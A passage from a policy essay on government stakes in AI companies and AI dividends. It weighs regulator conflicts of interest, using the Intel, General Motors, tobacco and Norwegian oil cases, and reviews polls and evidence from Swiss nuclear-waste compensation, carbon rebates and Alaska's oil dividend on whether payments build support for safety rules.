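| OpenAI's 5% | OpenAI's shareholders | Undecided | Undecided | $6 |
| Casar's tax | AI companies, and probably their customers | People in publicly funded jobs | Congress | Depends on unemployment |

### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company may hesitate to restrict it. But governments already have some financial interest in the success of companies, because they tax their profits. If OpenAI made a taxable profit of $10 billion, the 21% federal corporation tax would bring in $2.1 billion, and a 5% claim on the remaining profit would be worth $395 million. A small stake would therefore add less to the government's interest than the tax already does.

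But the tax applies to OpenAI's rivals as well, whereas shares in one company give officials a reason to favour it. The government's dealings with Intel support this worry. It took 9.9% of the company in August 2025. Mallaby cites a *New York Times* report that Lutnick then called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel for their chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the government dropped the profit-sharing terms of an earlier grant to Intel, and that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust run by his children manages the assets.

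Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware. The licences are a security measure meant to keep dangerous technology away from a rival, but the government now earns more when it grants them.

OpenAI's offer raises the same problem, because it became public while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a political move to win favour with the administration. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things. Sanders told Newsday that people like Altman and Trump may hope to "buy off the public" with 5%.

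His plan would create a larger conflict. If a safety order lowered the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, the yearly payout would fall by $35 billion. Health and housing programmes that relied on the money would need other funding, and their supporters would have a reason to oppose the order. The bill forbids using the fund to bail out AI companies, but a later Congress could spend other money on a rescue. The opinion piece *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail.

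Government ownership of a company does not always explain a regulator's failure to act against it. The US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later the company began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could cut out while the car was moving and disable the airbags. General Motors accepted claims for 124 deaths. The federal car safety regulator had considered investigating in 2010, while the government was an owner, and decided against it. But it had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any shares, and an official audit later blamed poor data analysis.

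### States that live on tobacco money

American states have a longer record of depending on a dangerous industry. In 1998, 46 of them settled lawsuits against the largest cigarette makers over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that, in amounts that rose or fell with the number of cigarettes they sold. The states owned no shares in the companies, but they now received less money when people smoked less.

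The payments also gave the states a reason to protect the tobacco companies. The agreement let the companies pay less if they lost customers to cigarette makers that hadn't signed it, unless the states passed laws imposing similar costs on those competitors, and the states passed such laws. Several states, including California and New Jersey, also sold bonds backed by future payments, which gave them the money early and made their finances more dependent on cigarette sales.

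In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that the bond might prevent it from making its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than thirty states, who had sued the company a few years earlier, then tried to keep it solvent by asking the judge to reduce the bond. The judge did so, and the state's highest court later overturned the verdict.

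The states spent very little of the money on preventing smoking. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, they expected $27.2 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes in the 2020 financial year, and budgeted 2.7% of it for prevention. This could be ordinary politics, since legislators tend to spend unrestricted money on whatever is most pressing.

The states kept adopting rules that reduced their settlement payments. They raised cigarette taxes, and most banned smoking in restaurants or workplaces. The share of adults who smoke has fallen by more than half since 1998. Dependence on the industry seems to have made states reluctant to let a large company fail, but it didn't stop them from discouraging smoking. If AI follows the same pattern, a public stake would do little harm to routine testing rules. It would be more likely to weaken an order to halt a major system or a fine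 large enough to threaten a developer's survival.

### Norway's oil company and its regulator

Norway tried to deal with this conflict from the start. In 1972, soon after the discovery of large oil fields in its waters, parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate Petroleum Directorate to supervise the industry, while a ministry set policy. This let Statoil pursue profit without writing the rules, and its supervisor did not depend on those profits. In 2004 the government also moved safety regulation into its own agency, away from the officials responsible for getting the most out of the oil fields.

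That November, gas leaked from a well beneath Statoil's Snorre A platform and could have destroyed it. The new safety agency found extensive failures in the company's planning, and Statoil later paid a fine of 80 million kroner. The state owned most of Statoil at the time, so the state bore most of the cost.

Norway also avoids investing its oil savings in companies it regulates. Its sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad, where it owns small stakes in thousands of companies, including the largest American technology firms. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, less than the 5% in Sanders's bill, and the fund can sell shares to raise the money.

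Copying Norway's structure might not produce the same results. *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011), by Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller, compared ten oil-producing countries and found that separating the oil company from its regulator worked where officials were highly capable and political parties competed for power. Where officials lacked capacity, keeping the two together could work better. The United States has capable agencies and political competition, but it has not separated investment from regulation. Patterson and Mallaby's guest, Jonathan Hillman, has tracked about 30 federal stakes in companies, worth $26.7 billion. The Commerce Department, which handled 17 of these deals, also grants export licences for advanced chips and houses the federal centre that tests AI models.

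Sanders's commission would combine the roles as well. Its members would have to promote both public safety and the fund's solvency, and the bill creates no separate safety regulator. A design closer to Norway's would give the shares to a fund with no say over AI rules and leave the rules to an agency whose budget doesn't depend on the fund.

### Shares with and without votes

Shares usually carry votes, and the proposals differ over whether the public should use them. Sanders wants the commission to vote against decisions that would harm people. Half the votes could block any proposal that needs a majority, and would usually be enough to elect the directors because many other shareholders don't vote. But shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model, so the commission would have to work through the directors it had helped elect, who would also have legal duties to the other shareholders.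 A regulator with the power to halt a system could act much faster.

A president who controlled the commission could also use the votes to press a company to build in a particular state, or to change what its chatbot tells people about the government.

The Intel stake is an example of ownership without much control. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. This keeps officials out of the company's decisions, but the conflict of interest remains because the government still regulates Intel and gains when its share price rises. Such an arrangement may even suit a developer best, because the developer keeps control and its regulator has a reason to be lenient.

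A golden share does the opposite, giving the government a veto but no claim on profits. The Trump administration obtained one in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel. The company now needs the government's consent to close certain plants or move production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let officials block the release of a dangerous model without costing the public any dividends. It is unclear how officials would use such a veto. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois while keeping its roughly 800 workers on the payroll, but it dropped the plan after Lutnick threatened to use the veto.

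## Whether sharing money wins support for rules

President Trump argues that government stakes in AI companies would make Americans like AI better, because they would benefit from it. Sharing the money would help AI safety regulation only if people want it and getting it makes them more willing to accept the rules. Polls show fairly clearly that Americans want a share. The effect on their view of the rules is much less certain, because no country has tried this with AI. The best evidence comes from payments linked to nuclear waste, carbon taxes and oil.

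### How popular a share would be

In late June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about a law that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half of them saw Senator Sanders's name attached to the idea. Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it, a gap that chance alone could produce in a sample of this size. The drop among Republicans was larger, from 59% to 48%, so the name probably does reduce their support.

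The survey question, as Verasight describes it, listed no drawbacks. Schena (2026) writes that such a fund would require many hard choices, and survey respondents who like the idea haven't had to make any of them. Gizmodo joked that even if the stock crashed, the public wouldn't have paid for it. That is probably part of the appeal, although many Americans already own some of these shares through their pensions.

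Support for sharing the money looks weaker when people see it listed alongside other policies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports an earlier June survey in which 1,000 adults chose from a list the policies they would ask for. A dividend for all Americans, funded by taxes on AI companies and data centres, came first with 39.9%, followed by free retraining (37.3%), easier access to unemployment benefits (36.3%) and an end to tax breaks for data centres (35.9%). The margin of error was 3.1 points, so the four are practically level.

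In the largest study, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), policies on jobs and training did significantly better than plans for ownership, taxation or income support. CSAIP, which develops policies for sharing AI's gains, ran the study with Blue Rose Research. It tested 79 economic policies, including data dividends and a sovereign wealth fund. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to either support or oppose it. Even after respondents had read the opposing arguments, 61 of the policies had more supporters than opponents, and the top dozen led by at least 70% to 30%. CSAIP notes that taxes and ownership plans are the least familiar ways of dealing with AI's economic effects, so opinions about them may still change.

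In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, called an earlier Blue Rose report on AI a Democratic messaging document because its last slide identified the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". The larger study is less open to this complaint because its respondents read both sides. CSAIP also had no obvious reason to make ownership plans look weak, since it wants the gains from AI to reach everyone.

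Other polls, mostly by groups on the left, had similar results. Data for Progress found that 74% of voters would tax AI companies to fund job training, but only 59% would do so to fund a basic income. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that, in a survey of about 2,500 working-class voters, 84% supported free training for displaced workers and 79% wanted companies to share productivity gains with their own workers through better pay, benefits or hours.

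Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. The most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. Yet people preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income because they valued the dignity and purpose of work.

Cash did better in a poll by Just Capital, which studies how companies treat the public. *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that almost every group's first choice was a direct payment funded by a tax on AI profits, though the youngest adults leaned towards public ownership, retraining and investment in AI safety.

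In Verasight's late June survey, 81% of respondents wanted the government to be able to block risky AI systems, more than supported the share. The totals imply that at least half supported both, but not that either view led to the other. Because the rules are already so popular, a payment would matter mainly if it made people accept a rule's costs or oppose its repeal.

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, ran for Congress on both AI safety rules and an AI dividend. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the dividend as insurance for workers who might lose their jobs. Bores lost to another supporter of safety rules, so his defeat is weak evidence about whether the dividend helped.

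### An offer that backfired in Switzerland

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people in the area where Switzerland planned to bury its less radioactive waste, and 50.8% said they would accept a repository in their community. When the economists asked the same people to suppose that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, acceptance fell to 24.6%.

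The offers ranged from $2,175 to $6,525 per person per year, and the amount made no difference. When the researchers raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who had refused, only one person accepted. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that in another survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, about half the drop in the first survey.

Economists would normally expect compensation to increase acceptance, since it adds a benefit and takes nothing away. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed the fall to crowding out, in which people become less willing to accept a burden out of civic duty once someone offers them money for it. Payment makes a resident's agreement look less like helping the country with a shared problem and more like selling the neighbours' safety.

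Suppose a resident thinks that living near the waste is as bad as losing $5,000 a year, but values doing a civic duty at $6,000. This person accepts the repository without payment. The government then offers $2,000, and the resident starts to treat the matter as a sale, so the value of doing the duty falls to $1,000. Duty and money are now worth $3,000 together, and the resident refuses.

In this example, any offer above $4,000 would win the resident back. Real residents turned down more than twice that, so many of them probably weren't weighing a smaller duty against a larger payment. Some may have thought the money was a bribe and refused on principle. A large offer might also have seemed like a sign of danger, but few respondents agreed with that when the researchers asked.

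The survey has weaknesses. It asked the same people both questions within minutes, so some may have reacted to the contrast, and no separate group heard only the paid offer. The payments were also hypothetical. Wolfenschiessen, the proposed host village, later accepted the repository when the deal included yearly payments to the municipality. That doesn't refute the survey, because a payment to a village budget may feel less like a bribe than a payment to each person.

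Related studies seldom found such a large reversal. In the late 1980s, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked Nevadans how they would vote on the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository if they received tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for twenty years. The rebates did not significantly raise or lower support. Kunreuther and Hank Jenkins-Smith later found that compensation could make Americans more willing to accept less frightening facilities, such as prisons and landfills, but did little to raise acceptance of nuclear waste facilities.

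Blood donation is the other classic test. In a Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, offering a small payment reduced the share of women willing to become donors from 52% to 30% but had no significant effect on men. Other studies found that lottery tickets and similar rewards increased donations. Frey and Jegen reviewed evidence from many countries and areas of life and concluded that crowding out happens and can outweigh the normal effect of a price. But Frey helped develop the theory, and researchers who have looked at the later evidence are less sure how often crowding out happens.

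The Swiss result is a poor guide to a national AI dividend, because people would receive the dividend whether or not they supported safety rules. Crowding out is more plausible if a developer or a government offers money to a town that is deciding on a data centre. Even there, few residents probably see hosting a company's computers as a civic duty, so the money may do little to reduce their willingness to accept one.

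Paying people could change how they respond to an order to halt an AI system. Some might accept a month without the system because they want to help prevent a disaster. If the government paid them for the lost month, they might start to ask whether the payment was large enough.

### Carbon taxes that pay people back

A carbon tax with a rebate is the clearest example of a government attaching a payment to an unpopular rule. The tax makes fossil fuels more expensive, and the government returns much of the revenue as an equal payment to each person or household. People who use less energy than average get back more than they pay. In surveys about hypothetical taxes, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that returning the revenue could win majority support in the United States and Germany for a tax of $50 to $70 a tonne, provided other rich countries adopted similar taxes.

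Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) studied the only two countries that had combined a carbon tax with rebates. They surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, while the federal government introduced a carbon charge and paid the first rebates. Of the 3,313 people who answered the first survey, 899 completed all five. About 80% of households in provinces with the federal charge received more in rebates than they paid in charges.

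Many recipients didn't know this. After the first payments, 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly believed they had received one. The average respondent in Saskatchewan estimated the rebate at $268, when it was actually $444, and Conservative voters gave lower estimates than others. By the end, support for carbon pricing in Ontario was within two points of where it had started. In Saskatchewan it had risen by five points, but only to 32%.

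Because awareness was low, the researchers tried showing a random half of 605 people in the two provinces a tax form with their own rebate on it. Those people raised their estimates of the rebate, but their support for carbon pricing didn't change. They also became more likely to believe the tax cost them more than they got back, especially if they were Conservatives. Perhaps seeing the figure prompted them to compare it with everything they disliked about the tax.

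Awareness was even lower in Switzerland, which has returned revenue from its levy since 2008. In December 2019 every resident was getting a discount of 5.35 francs a month on health insurance. Of the 1,050 people surveyed, 12% knew that most of the revenue went back to the public, and 85% didn't know about the discount. Here the information helped a little. People who had to look up their insurance form and then saw the discount highlighted were 0.19 points more favourable to the levy on a four-point scale. But they were no more willing to accept an increase, even one of three centimes per litre of heating oil.

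These experiments tested information about a payment, which may affect support less than the payment itself. Both governments had also paid the money through a tax return or an insurance bill, where it was easy to miss, and a cheque might have won more support. But distrust can also keep a visible payment from winning support. After the Yellow Vest protests against fuel taxes in France, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked people about a tax that would fund an equal dividend for every adult. About 70% of households would have gained, but only 14% of respondents expected to.

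### The end of Canada's consumer charge

Canada then tried to make the rebate more visible by paying it directly into people's bank accounts every three months from July 2022. By 2024 a family of four in Ontario was receiving $1,120 a year. Many people still didn't recognise the money, partly because some banks labelled the deposits so vaguely that the government changed the law to make them identify the rebate by name.

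Meanwhile, fuel prices rose and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned on the slogan "axe the tax". The Liberal government weakened its case in 2023 by exempting heating oil, which mostly helped the Atlantic provinces. Mark Carney, a Liberal, became prime minister in March 2025 and on the same day reduced the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. The last rebate went out in April, shortly before an election that the Liberals won. The party that had created the scheme evidently thought ending it would lose it fewer votes than keeping it.

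Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge, which came with a payment to households. Carney kept the separate carbon price on large industrial emitters, which sent households no cheque. This was probably because voters felt the cost of only the consumer charge. The industrial price applied to a limited number of companies, and drivers didn't see it at the petrol station. AI safety rules resemble the industrial price much more than the consumer charge.

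The Swiss levy lasted longer than Canada's charge, although hardly anyone knew about its rebate. It applies to heating fuels but not motor fuels. Voters narrowly rejected an increase in June 2021, but the existing levy continued. As in Canada, whether the rule survived seems to have depended more on how visible the cost was than on how visible the payment was.

Recipients of a carbon rebate had a direct reason to defend the tax, since the rebate would disappear with it. An AI dividend would give them no such reason, because it would continue if Congress repealed a requirement to test models. It might even grow if AI companies became more profitable. Developers pay for testing, so most people would also have no cost for the dividend to offset. The carbon cases therefore give little reason to expect that a dividend would lead its recipients to defend safety rules.

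A closer equivalent to the rebate would be a refund for people who lose a service they depend on. A regulator that halted an AI system could require the developer to return subscription fees and help hospitals or small firms switch to another product. Dividing the company's fines among the public would achieve much less, since a $500 million fine would come to about $1.50 per American.

### Alaska's oil dividend

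Alaska has paid its residents a share of resource wealth for longer than any other American state. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income in the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 almost every resident has received a yearly dividend linked to the fund's investments. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, though it reached $3,284 in 2022 and was $1,000 in 2025.

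Governor Jay Hammond, who championed the dividend, wanted Alaskans to have a personal reason to stop politicians from spending the fund. This worked well. In 1999, about 83% of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap. He withdrew from the next election while trailing badly, and Mike Dunleavy won it after promising larger payments.

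Alaskans have not defended taxes on the oil industry in the same way. In 2014 they narrowly voted to keep a tax cut for oil companies, and in 2020 about 58% rejected a higher tax on the largest fields. Oil companies provide many of the state's jobs and spent far more on these campaigns than their opponents did, which probably mattered more than the dividend, since it depends mostly on financial markets. Still, decades of payments had evidently not given Alaskans a strong wish to collect more money from the companies.

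The dividend didn't prevent stricter safety rules either. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off the Alaskan coast in 1989, the state legislature strengthened its requirements for preventing and cleaning up spills. Alaskans had been receiving dividends for seven years by then. Anger over the spill outweighed any worry about the industry's profits, at least for rules that allowed oil production to continue.

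An AI dividend would probably build support for itself in the same way, as politicians promised to raise it and voters punished those who cut it. That would help a public fund survive changes of government, but it would help a safety regulator only if the law tied the regulator to the fund. Paying for the regulator from the fund could backfire. Since 2018 Alaska has also used its fund's earnings to pay for government, so the dividend now competes with schools and other services for the same money. An AI safety agency that relied on a public fund would have to compete for money with a dividend that every voter receives.

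Alaska's dividend is also far larger than the payments most AI proposals could deliver soon. People seem more likely to organise to defend $1,000 a year than the $6 that OpenAI's offer might yield.

### A complaint about ownership

An AI dividend would address a different complaint than a carbon rebate does. Drivers objected to a cost that the rule imposed, whereas people who resent AI's gains object to who owns the companies and who gets the money. Regulators didn't create that inequality, and testing models won't change it. A small payment may not satisfy people who mind billionaires' power more than their own lack of income, which is one reason Sanders wants voting shares as well as dividends.

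The payment could still help indirectly. By Levi's reasoning, a reliable dividend might convince some people that the state doesn't work only for the companies, and they might then trust its decisions about AI safety. But people would have to notice the payment, credit the government for it and trust a different agency more as a result, and many Canadians didn't notice their payments.

A dividend might instead calm the anger that gets strict rules passed. An experiment could test both possibilities before the government pays for a dividend. Researchers could describe the same order, halting a popular AI system for a month, to three randomly assigned groups. They would tell one group that the government pays everyone an AI dividend of $100, another that it pays $1,000, and the third that it pays nothing. They would then ask people whether they would accept the order and whether they would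 vote against a politician who repealed the power to issue it. Each group would need about 1,600 people to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points on an evenly split question. A fourth group could hear that the developer must refund users for the lost month, which would show whether compensating people for the rule's own cost wins more support than giving them a share of the industry's wealth.
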